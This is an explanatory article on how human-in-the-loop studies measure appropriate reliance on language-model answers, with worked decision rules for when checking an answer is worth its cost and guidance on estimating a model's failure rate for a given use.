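# How studies with human checkers show when to trust a language model and when to intervene

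## The question and its basic terms

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a request. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The answers are often right, but wrong answers tend to read just as fluently, so users have to decide for each answer whether to accept it, check it first or do the work themselves. Researchers in human-computer interaction, medicine and software engineering study when each choice is right. Their studies have people in the loop, meaning that participants grade the model's answers or try to use them.

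A user asks a chatbot when her state tax return is due, and it gives her a date. She can put the date in her calendar, spend a few minutes comparing it with the tax agency's website, or ignore it and work out the deadline from the agency's instructions. To *check* an answer is to inspect it before using it, which takes time or effort. To *intervene* is to correct or reject the output, or to take over the task. People who check an answer and find nothing wrong accept it, and people also reject answers on a hunch, without checking.

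In November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to his grandmother's funeral. According to the site's chatbot, he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Reseller News' *Air Canada chatbot error underscores AI's enterprise liability danger* reports that the airline's real policy, available on the same site, required an application in advance. Moffatt bought the tickets, the airline refused the discount, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Mondaq's *A Word Of Caution* points out that the ruling leaves open whether the chatbot used AI or a fixed script, but the customer's position was the same either way. Moffatt could have checked the policy page quickly, but the tribunal noted that the airline could not explain why that page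 was more reliable than its chatbot, and a customer is unlikely to know either.

### Judges and users

People have two roles in these studies. For the evaluation, a *judge* decides whether an answer is acceptable. A *user* decides whether to act on the answer, and the researchers record that decision as data.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) needed both judges and users for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The judges were seven doctors. Three of them wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The other four listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers turned the doctors' answers into a key and scored everything against it, so the doctors didn't have to grade live conversations. The users were 1,298 members of the British public, about three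 quarters of whom had a chatbot to help them. They had to say what they might be suffering from and what they would do about it.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates a failure from the judgement that a failure occurred, because the judging procedure can miss real failures and mark acceptable answers as failures. In a study with users, such a mistake also distorts the record of what the user did. If the answer key contains the same wrong date as the chatbot's reply, a user who spots the error is recorded as having rejected a right answer. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, built their user study from a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. To guard against faulty questions and answers, they dropped questions that earlier reviewers had flagged, then ran a stronger model on the pool and checked by hand every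 question it got wrong.

The word "judge" has a second meaning in this literature. In psychologists' judge-advisor framework, the "judge" is the person who receives the advice, which makes that person the user as defined above. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes this framework as the usual template for studies of advice.

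### Trust and reliance

*Reliability* is the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer under stated conditions of use. Those conditions are the requests a user makes, how often they make them, and in what setting. *Trust* is a person's belief or attitude that the model will get something right. *Reliance* is the act of using the model's answer. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they mostly have to ask people about trust.

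The basic terms come from earlier research on automation in general. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on a machine and "disuse" for the neglect of a useful one. Lee and See kept both terms in *Trust in automation* (2004) and distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Their examples include pilots who left the autopilot in control while it crashed their Airbus A320 and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

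Lee and See also explained why trust alone does not determine whether someone uses a system. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In a 2026 company survey reported by Quartz, 46% of Americans said they trust AI for tax advice, while 21% said they would use it to help do their taxes that year. At least a quarter of respondents therefore trusted AI for tax advice but did not plan to use it on their own taxes.

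People may also rely on a model more than their stated caution suggests. Most of the software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) reported caution about adopting a model's output without review, yet many of them, especially those early or midway in their careers, often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues. This evidence is limited, since an engineer can consult a model first and still review its output carefully. But it suggests that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people do. After reviewing 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, finding that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

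### The four outcomes

Whether reliance was a good idea depends on the answer. Crossing the judge's verdict with the user's decision gives four cells.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

If the chatbot's date is correct and the user enters it in her calendar, she has relied on it appropriately. If the date is correct but she rejects it, she has under-relied and spends an afternoon reading instructions. If the date is wrong and she uses it, she has over-relied and her return is late. The standard term for rejecting a wrong date is also "appropriate reliance", even though she doesn't rely on the chatbot in that case.

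Of the answers a user sees, the over-reliance rate is the percentage of wrong ones that she accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the percentage of right ones that she rejects. A user who accepts everything from a model that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time. Her under-reliance rate is 0%, but her over-reliance rate is 100%. Her accuracy comes entirely from the model, so it will fall to 50% if she moves to a kind of question that the model gets right half the time.

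Filling in the table requires both coordinates, and records of everyday use rarely supply them. For *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) collected 368,644 replies that people typed after a chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on, but this was not necessarily over-reliance, because the logs do not show whether the claim was right or whether the user had first looked at the agency's notice in another window. Even a visible check may be weak, because a user who types "are you sure?" is asking the same system that produced the claim.

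Raees and Papangelis raise a different problem with the table. A person who already believed that the return was due on April 15, and whose chatbot then produces April 15, lands in the "accepts" column without having relied on anything. About half of the experiments in their review therefore take the user's own first answer into account. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, show how this works. Their 400 participants answered a question alone, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. For the analysis of reliance, Bo and colleagues kept only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagreed, and computed two shares:

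- *relative LLM reliance*: of the cases where the advice was better than the person's own answer, the share in which the person switched to it;
- *relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the advice was no better, the share in which the person stayed put.

Dividing the first share by one minus the second compares how often people follow good advice with how often they follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often, so their choices carry no information about which advice is good.

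The choice of denominator changes the numbers a good deal. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that question-answering teams missed 3.9% of chances for help and were misled 1.7% of the time. The second figure covers only cases in which the humans started out right, so it leaves out teams that swapped one wrong answer for another.

The refinement is of limited help to the user with the deadline. She asked because she did not know the date, so she has no first answer to compare. The relevant comparison for her is between the chatbot's date and the one she would have found by herself. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses this comparison in its version of the table, with rows for advice that is better than, similar to or worse than what the person would have reached alone.

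No version of the table records why a user accepted an answer. Someone who confirms the date on the agency's page before accepting it goes in the same cell as someone who accepts it without checking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticizes outcome measures in general because they cannot distinguish rational reliance from blind compliance. Ibrahim and colleagues add that much chatbot use involves no clear decision to accept or reject. A long reply may be partly right, a user may keep its structure but discard its facts, and career advice may have no correct answer to score it against. A question about a deadline is easier to score, and most of the experiments resemble that case more than they resemble open-ended conversation.

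### What an average score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually with known answers, and the main result is normally the share a model gets right. If a chatbot scores 95% on a benchmark of tax questions, that does not necessarily mean a date it gives a user has a 95% chance of being correct.

The average does not show, though, which questions make up the missing 5%. When the personal-finance site NerdWallet tested chatbots for *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, the replies several times had the testers filing in the wrong state, and the tools seemed stronger on federal rules than on state ones. Someone who has lived and worked in one state for years may never run into that weakness, while someone who moved in July, and whose question depends on which state gets the return, may run into it at once. Their chances of a wrong answer differ even though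 the model and its score are the same. Zhao bases his argument for treating reliability as specific to a user on this difference. He allows that a benchmark can count as evidence of reliability when its questions match the intended use, or when somebody has justified the link between them. Whether they match is a sampling problem that the score alone does not settle.

Benchmark questions are also better posed than real ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap. In a medical test case, somebody has already turned the patient's story into an orderly description, and doing that is a large part of a doctor's work. A tax benchmark would likewise state the taxpayer's residence and filing status, whereas a real user might just ask "when are my taxes due?"

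The outcome also depends on what the user does with the reply. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full written scenario. In conversation with participants, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so they often received correct information but didn't use it. The choice was not easy, since the conversations contained 2.21 suggested conditions on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is not much better than picking from the suggestions at random.

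Chang and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy alone only partly predicted the accuracy of people using it, in their case on exam questions. They compared the two accuracies question by question for two models and got a correlation of about 0.45, where 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly. Noise from small samples explains some of the shortfall, but they estimate that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had simply reproduced the models' own accuracy. The stronger model alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one, but the difference shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first.

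Both studies used models from 2024, and the figures would surely differ with the much stronger models of late 2026. A newer model may well ask the user which state she lives in, which would improve the conversation. But a test without users would still not measure whether she reads the reply properly.

### Three measurements

A user could work with a boundary between requests she can hand over to the model and requests whose answers she should check. A *safe operating region* is a set of requests for which the model rarely errs or people reliably notice when it does. To find the region's boundary, researchers need to know how often the model errs on each kind of request and how well people detect those errors.

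Deciding when to check a model's answers requires both the model's error rate and the share of errors that users catch. Suppose a model gets 10% of one kind of request wrong, and users catch nine of every ten mistakes because the mistakes are obvious. One answer in a hundred is then wrong and still gets used. On another kind of request, the model is wrong only 2% of the time, but its errors are plausible dates that nobody questions, so two answers in a hundred are wrong and get used. If the boundary between trusting and checking were based on error rates alone, users would check the first kind of answer and accept the second unchecked.

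The two figures also usually come from separate studies. In their experiment, Bo and colleagues made the advice on the multiple-choice questions wrong half the time so that there would be enough errors to observe. Mistakes that researchers place on purpose are called *seeded errors*. They show how people respond to bad advice, but not how often a real model would give it. A benchmark can measure that rate, but it doesn't show how people respond.

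The third measurement is the harm each kind of error does, which varies with the setting. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is the worse error for community health workers, because a worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. That ordering does not hold everywhere. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate diagnosis from an AI system, which could lead to preventable deaths. The difference seems to depend on the quality of the fallback. The health worker has a decent one, and so does the taxpayer, who can read the agency's page.

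Checking also takes effort, and how much depends partly on what the answer gives the user to work with. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the chatbot answers they analysed invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% included a written-out web address. A user who receives "according to the agency's official notice" without a link has to find the notice before she can read it. The check is worthwhile if the loss she can expect from an unnoticed error outweighs the effort of finding and reading the notice.

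## When checking an answer is worth its cost

The user with the tax deadline can accept the chatbot's date, check it first or work it out by hand. Each choice has an expected cost, meaning what it would cost her on average if she faced the same situation many times. The best choice is the one with the lowest expected cost, which depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is right;
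- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer;
- *r*, the cost of doing the task by hand;
- *c*, the cost of a check;
- *d*, the share of wrong answers that the check catches;
- *f*, the share of right answers that the check wrongly rejects.

### The cost of each choice

A person who accepts the answer loses nothing if it is right and *L* if it is wrong, so her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. If she does the task by hand instead, she loses *r*, assuming she gets it right.

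If she checks, she always pays *c*. When the answer is wrong, the check misses the error with probability 1 − d and she loses *L*. Otherwise she catches the error and does the task by hand for *r*. When the answer is right, there is still a chance *f* of a false alarm, which also sends her off to do the task by hand. The total is

c + (1 − p)[(1 − d)L + dr] + pfr

Suppose a wrong date costs her $200 in penalties, working through the tax agency's instructions takes $30 worth of her time, and checking its website takes $5 worth. The website check catches only 80% of wrong dates, because she sometimes lands on last year's page, and it leads her to reject 5% of right ones.

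| Chance the answer is right | Accept | Check | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $10.00 | $9.63 | $30.00 |
| 0.80 | $40.00 | $19.00 | $30.00 |
| 0.50 | $100.00 | $37.75 | $30.00 |

Checking is the best option by a small margin at 0.95 and by a clear margin at 0.80. At 0.50 she should do the task herself, because the check would still miss one in five wrong dates, and those misses alone would cost her $20 on average.

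Setting the costs equal to each other gives the exact boundaries. She should accept the answer without checking if

p > [d(L − r) − c] / [d(L − r) + fr]

and do the task by hand if

p < [(1 − d)(L − r) + c] / [(1 − d)(L − r) + (1 − f)r]

With her numbers the boundaries are 0.953 and 0.624, and checking is best anywhere between them.

Now suppose the check catches only half of the wrong dates. At p = 0.95, checking costs $12.18 and accepting still costs $10, so she should accept. The range in which checking is best shrinks from both ends, to between 0.793 and 0.925. If the check catches less than about a quarter of errors, checking is never the best choice, and she should accept above 0.85 and do the task by hand below it. Someone who is bad at checking should therefore check less, accepting some answers that a better checker would look into and doing more of the doubtful tasks herself.

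Doctors have used this rule since the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient, test first or do neither. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the version that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980, which has the same form as the two boundaries above. Accepting an answer corresponds to treating the patient. The benefit of treating someone who is ill becomes *r*, the work saved by accepting a right answer, and the harm of treating someone who is healthy becomes L − r. Without a test there is one threshold, 0.85 for the taxpayer. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an imperfect test splits that threshold into two.

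### The two-threshold policy

Before doing a proper check, a user often has some easily obtained hint about whether an answer is right, such as a second program's score or whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call this hint weak verification. They work out how to combine it with strong verification, which takes more effort but always gives the correct verdict, such as a careful inspection by a person.

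The weak check gives each answer a score *w* between 0 and 1. The policy then accepts the answer, rejects it or runs the strong check. For their theorem, Kiyani and colleagues assume that the score is calibrated, so that 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right. The policy can then use the score in place of *p*.

Their objective adds up three costs. Each strong check costs 1. A weight λ₁ multiplies the share of wrong answers that the policy accepts unchecked, which is the over-reliance rate, and a weight λ₂ multiplies the share of right answers that it rejects unchecked, which is the under-reliance rate. Because these are shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers, turning them into a cost per answer takes a division: *a* is λ₁ divided by the proportion of all answers that are wrong, and *b* is λ₂ divided by the proportion that are right. For an answer with score *w*, the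 expected costs are then

- accept: a(1 − w)
- reject: bw
- strong check: 1

Accepting has a lower expected loss than checking when a(1 − w) < 1, which means w > 1 − 1/a. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than checking when bw < 1, which means w < 1/b. Between these thresholds, the strong check has the lowest expected loss. Suppose 80% of answers are right and both weights are 4. Then a = 4/0.2 = 20 and b = 4/0.8 = 5, so the policy accepts above 0.95, rejects below 0.20 and checks everything else. If 1/a + 1/b is greater than 1, the losses from errors are too small to justify the strong check at any w, and the policy switches from rejecting to accepting at w = a/(a + b).

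The taxpayer's rule reduces to this one if her check is perfect, with d = 1 and f = 0. A wrong answer costs her at least *r* whatever she does, so subtracting (1 − p)r from all three of her costs doesn't change their order. That leaves (1 − p)(L − r) for accepting, pr for doing the task by hand and *c* for checking. Dividing by *c* gives a = (L − r)/c = 34 and b = r/c = 6. A perfect $5 check would be worth making when *p* is between about 0.17 and 0.97.

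Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 80% of answers are right and the weak check gives every answer a score of 0.8, the score is perfectly calibrated, but in the example with thresholds at 0.20 and 0.95, every answer would go to the strong check. To be useful, the score also has to be *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1.

Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also built an algorithm that doesn't assume they are. The operator sets targets for the two error rates, and the algorithm adjusts its thresholds as the results of strong checks come in. It also sends a random few of the answers it is confident about to the strong check, because otherwise it would get no feedback on the ones it accepts. Similarly, a user who never checks the answers she trusts is unlikely to find out that her threshold is too low.

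They tested the algorithm on Sudoku puzzles and mathematics problems. With a strong check at every step, the system solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1% and used 2.87, and with the weak check alone it solved 33.6%. The algorithm saved fewer strong checks on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less sharp. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when the system checked every step.

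The algorithm did worse in a later test. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, ran it on four sets of questions that alternated between easy and hard, with one of two small language models as the weak check. The target was to accept at most 20% of wrong answers, but the algorithm accepted between 26% and 84%. On one set of mathematics problems, the small models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. Missing the target doesn't contradict the mathematical guarantee, which includes an allowance for short runs. With 500 wrong answers in a run and a one-in-ten chance of a strong check on each confident decision, the allowance is more than 40 percentage points at 95% confidence. Hajihashemi and Shen met the target on all four sets by switching between the two small models and counting how many of the generator's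 other attempts agreed with the answer.

### When the checker and the employer want different things

The taxpayer bears both the effort of checking and the loss from a mistake. An employee who checks a model's work also bears the effort, but much of the loss from a mistake falls on the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models what a rational worker would do in this position and how much value the institution gets from it.

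The worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI system and, if so, how much effort *s* to spend on verifying the output, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system succeeds with probability p_a and the worker with probability p_w, so work by hand can also fail. Workers differ in two abilities: β is their efficiency at the task itself, and α is their skill at verification. The chance of detecting an error, φ(s), rises with both α and *s*. It does the job that *d* does in the taxpayer's rule, except that the worker now chooses it by choosing *s*. A worker who detects an error redoes the task, so a delegated task succeeds with probability

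p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The worker gains b_W from a success, loses ℓ_W from a failure and bears the full burden of the effort. The institution has its own gain b_I and loss ℓ_I, and it counts only a fraction ξ of the worker's burden.

In the paper's main example, p_a = 0.65, p_w = 0.75, b_W = 8, ℓ_W = 6, b_I = 14, ℓ_I = 12 and ξ = 0.3. Doing the task costs the worker 5(1 − β), and verification costs *s*. The function φ is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs).

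For a worker with β = 0.5, the task takes effort valued at 2.5. Delegating without verification saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The worker loses 0.1 × (8 + 6) = 1.4 from the lower chance, for a net gain of 1.1. The institution loses 0.1 × (14 + 12) = 2.6 and values the saved effort at only 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, for a net loss of 1.85.

Verification is worthwhile for this worker only if α is above about 0.18. The system gets 35% of tasks wrong, and each error caught is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker. The first bit of effort detects errors at a rate of 2α, so it gains the worker 0.35 × 8 × 2α = 5.6α per unit of effort, minus 1 for the effort itself. The table shows the model's gains, relative to doing the task by hand, for three workers, one of them with two different AI systems.

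| Efficiency β | Verification skill α | AI success p_a | Worker's best choice | Worker's gain | Institution's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 | Delegate, no verification | +1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | Delegate, s ≈ 0.67 | +1.55 | +0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.65 | Work by hand | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Delegate, no verification | +0.30 | −1.00 |

The skilled verifier in the second row catches about 40% of the system's errors, and both sides gain. But the institution would prefer more effort. Raising s to 1 would increase its gain to 1.13 and leave the worker only about 0.05 worse off.

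The last two rows show how a better AI system can make the institution worse off. This worker is quick at the task but poor at verification. When the system succeeds 65% of the time, the worker prefers to do the task by hand. At 70%, the worker prefers to delegate, although the system is still less reliable than the worker and nobody verifies its output.

A small improvement in verification skill can also leave the institution worse off. A worker with β = 0.8 does the task by hand until α reaches about 0.35, then switches abruptly to delegating with substantial verification. At that point the institution loses about 0.2, because the worker verifies well enough to save effort but not well enough to make up for the system's mistakes.

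If the institution can observe verification, it can reward workers for it directly. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the skill at which the first worker starts to verify from 0.18 to 0.14. The change is modest, and a worker with skill α = 0.1 would still verify nothing.

All of this is theory, and Huang and colleagues describe their one application to real data as an illustration rather than a test. They took 38 chest X-ray cases from a single clinician and counted a case as a success if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. By their percentages, the clinician alone succeeded in 17 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. From this they infer that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. The estimate rests on a difference of one case, so it is weak evidence even about this clinician.

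### Uncertain odds and losses

The taxpayer doesn't know *p*, so she has to act on an estimate. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is right 97% of the time and accepts its date, but the true figure is 90%. Accepting costs her $20 on average and checking would have cost $12.75, so the mistake costs $7.25. If she thinks the figure is 90% when it is really 97%, she checks unnecessarily and loses only about $2.38. With these stakes, overconfidence costs about three times as much as excess caution. Small errors near the boundary hardly matter, since at *p* = 0.95 the wrong choice costs her less than 40 cents.

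She therefore needs only a rough estimate of *p*, which can come from graded answers to similar questions or from a signal about the individual answer. But in the delegation model, even a small mistake can change a worker's behavior completely. The quick worker who verifies poorly will delegate if they believe p_a is 0.70 when it is really 0.65. The institution then loses 2.3 per task, and the worker loses 0.4 without realizing it.

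The burden of a check, *c*, isn't fixed either. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulated users who read a mix of human and AI answers and chose whether to accept, verify or discard each one. Verification used up a limited supply of effort, which partly recovered between sessions, and users who had run out accepted answers they would have preferred to verify. Users with limited effort verified 34.5% of the answers, compared with 70.2% when effort was unlimited. The simulation illustrates that *c* should include more than the minutes spent, because checking a trivial answer may use up attention needed later for a serious one, but it can't show how often real people check. Time limits have a similar effect in the model by Huang and colleagues, because some workers who would rather do the task by hand no longer have time and delegate it without verification.

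Losses may be even harder to estimate than odds. Medicine has had the most practice, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is still no agreed way to set the treatment threshold, despite repeated attempts. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* reports that clinicians mostly weigh harms and benefits by intuition. They may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

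The taxpayer can partly avoid the problem by finding the loss at which checking and accepting cost the same. At p = 0.95, that is an *L* of about $191, so she only has to judge whether a late return would cost her more or less than that. This works well when the loss is a fine. It's less helpful for a wrong dose of medicine, although that loss is usually so far above the break-even point that its exact size doesn't matter.

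Using averages can also misstate the expected loss. According to *The threshold model revisited*, the classic medical model treats the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes as independent, which they may not be. A chatbot's error rate and the loss from each error may also be related. Suppose half of a user's questions are simple, with a 2% chance of error and a $50 loss per error, and the other half are complicated, with a 10% chance of error and a $350 loss. Multiplying the average error rate by the average loss gives 0.06 × $200 = $12 per answer. The actual expected loss is $18, because errors are more likely on the questions where they cost more.

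### Checks that fail where the model fails

The formula uses a single value for *d*, but a check may well catch the smallest share of errors on questions that are hard for the model. At p = 0.80, checking cost the taxpayer $19 in total and was clearly the best choice. If the check catches only 30% of errors on questions of that difficulty, the total rises to $36, and she would do better to spend $30 working out the date herself. Relying on the average catch rate of 80% would lead her to the wrong choice. The policy by Kiyani and colleagues has a similar weakness, which they acknowledge. It uses only the weak score, not the question, so it controls error rates on average but not for each kind of question.

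A second check helps less when it misses the same errors as the first. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%. But *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that when two checkers share blind spots, their joint miss rate approaches that of either one alone, here 20%.

A chatbot used to check another may miss its mistakes, because models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law,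 two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the models had the right answer 98.4% of the time.

A second review can still find more errors if a different model does it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material, in a fresh session, plus one by another company's model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But using both models didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the second model may have helped because it was more capable rather than because it was different.

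*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Knight and Leveson in which programmers who worked independently made some of the same mistakes. It argues that a person and a model should still share fewer mistakes than two models do, because they learn in different ways from different material. That is plausible, but the supporting evidence comes from image recognition and malware detection. A person checking a tax deadline from memory may have picked up the same common misconception as the model. Looking the date up on the agency's website avoids this problem. She could still be misled by last year's page, but that error would be unrelated to the chatbot's.

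## Estimating how often a model fails in a given use

The decision rule requires a value for *p*, the chance that an answer is right. The taxpayer can estimate *p* by grading a sample of the chatbot's answers, or she can use an estimate from someone who has done so. Someone else's estimate applies to her only if it came from requests like hers and the grading was sound.

### Naming the use and the failure

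Since reliability differs between users, Zhao wants evaluators to estimate how often a particular group of users will encounter a particular failure while the service stays the same. His example is a customer-support chatbot that answers billing questions but cannot change accounts. The company would accept the chatbot only if it were 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. The numbers are invented, and Zhao offers the procedure as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated.

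The wording of a claim about how often a model fails settles choices that affect the result, such as which unit to count. If one reply in a five-reply conversation is wrong, the failure rate is 20% per reply but 100% per conversation. Zhao counts conversations and says the evaluator must decide in advance how to score those that customers abandon or the chatbot hands to a human.

Another is severity. In Zhao's example, serious failures include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details and a false statement that the dispute is resolved, but not awkward phrasing. The taxpayer would likewise want separate error rates for wrong deadlines and trivial slips, because the loss *L* in her decision rule is $200 for a wrong deadline and close to nothing for a slip.

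The evaluator also has to decide how to count avoidance, meaning responses that give no answer, such as refusals. Suppose a chatbot avoids 20 of 100 tax questions and gets 8 of the other 80 wrong. Its error rate is 8% of all questions but 10% of the questions it answered. A taxpayer who has already received an answer needs the 10% figure. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot would also want to know that it avoided 20 questions.

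### Sampling requests as they occur

Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of recipe questions and 10% of tax questions wrong. A home cook who asks about recipes 90% of the time and about tax 10% of the time meets errors at a rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

A bookkeeper with the opposite habits gets errors from the same chatbot at a rate of 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%, nearly five times the cook's rate. With more kinds of request, the overall rate is still the sum of each kind's share of use multiplied by its error rate. More than half of the cook's errors come from the tenth of her requests that concern tax, so she may want to check the tax answers and accept the recipes.

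Real differences between kinds of question can be larger than this. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Its estimated reliability at reading therefore depended heavily on the share of questions the evaluators took from each set, and they had no data on how often real users would ask each kind.

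A user could estimate her own mix of requests from her last hundred. A company can use its logs, although privacy rules may limit what it keeps, and rare kinds of request may hardly appear.

Many tests aren't designed to match actual use. Zhao separates *debug testing*, in which developers look for failures in order to fix them, from *acceptance testing*, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. Debug testers deliberately pick hard or suspicious cases, so the failure rate they find can be far higher than a user would see. The number of faults found is also a poor guide to how often failures will occur in use. A study of nine large IBM software products found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. By Zhao's arithmetic, fixing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes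 a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. This is good evidence of how they handle propaganda, but not of how often they get the news wrong in general, because most questions about the news don't have a falsehood built into them.

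An evaluator can still estimate the failure rate from a test that oversamples hard questions if she knows how common each kind of question is in use. She could grade 150 recipe answers and 150 tax answers, then weight the two error rates by how often the cook asks each kind of question. She can use the same 300 grades for the bookkeeper by changing the weights. But the questions within each kind still have to be typical, and weighting can't make up for a kind of request that the test left out.

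### How many answers to grade

If the true error rate is ε, the chance that *n* independent answers are all correct is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1% and *n* = 300, that chance is 4.9%, so an evaluator who finds no errors in 300 answers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%. For other sample sizes, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An evaluator who finds no errors in 30 answers can therefore say only that the rate is under 10%, and would need 3,000 answers with no errors to say that it is under 0.1%.

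If one of the 300 answers is wrong, the best estimate is 0.33%, but the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, which is too high to support a claim of "under 1%". With one error, the evaluator would need about 473 answers to support that claim. Similarly, Zhao's support chatbot has an estimated failure rate of 1.8%, which is below the 2.5% limit, but its upper bound is 2.9%. The company should not accept the chatbot on that evidence, although the true rate may well be low enough.

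The bound also applies only to the mix of requests that the evaluator sampled. If the model correctly answers all 300 requests in the cook's proportions, the bound for that mix is 1%. Only 30 of those requests are about tax, so the bound for tax alone is 10%, and the bookkeeper can't use the 1% figure.

All of this assumes that the answers are independent, and related questions are not. Suppose the evaluator writes 30 tax questions and words each one in ten ways. If the chatbot has a filing rule wrong, it will probably fail all ten versions of the question about that rule. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

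1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of answers in each group and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 300 answers are then worth about 55 independent ones, and a clean result supports "under 5.5%". If ρ is 1, they are worth 30. Asking one question repeatedly is useful for seeing how its answer varies from run to run, but it adds little about other questions.

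Zhao mentions less obvious groups of answers, such as those that draw on the same retrieved documents, come from the same user or follow from earlier turns in a conversation. An evaluator who ignores these links will report too narrow a range of uncertainty.

### The judge as an instrument

Judges make errors too. A lay judge can probably tell whether a recipe leaves out the oven temperature, but may accept a plausible filing deadline that a tax adviser would reject. Hiring several lay judges doesn't necessarily help because, as Zhao points out, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

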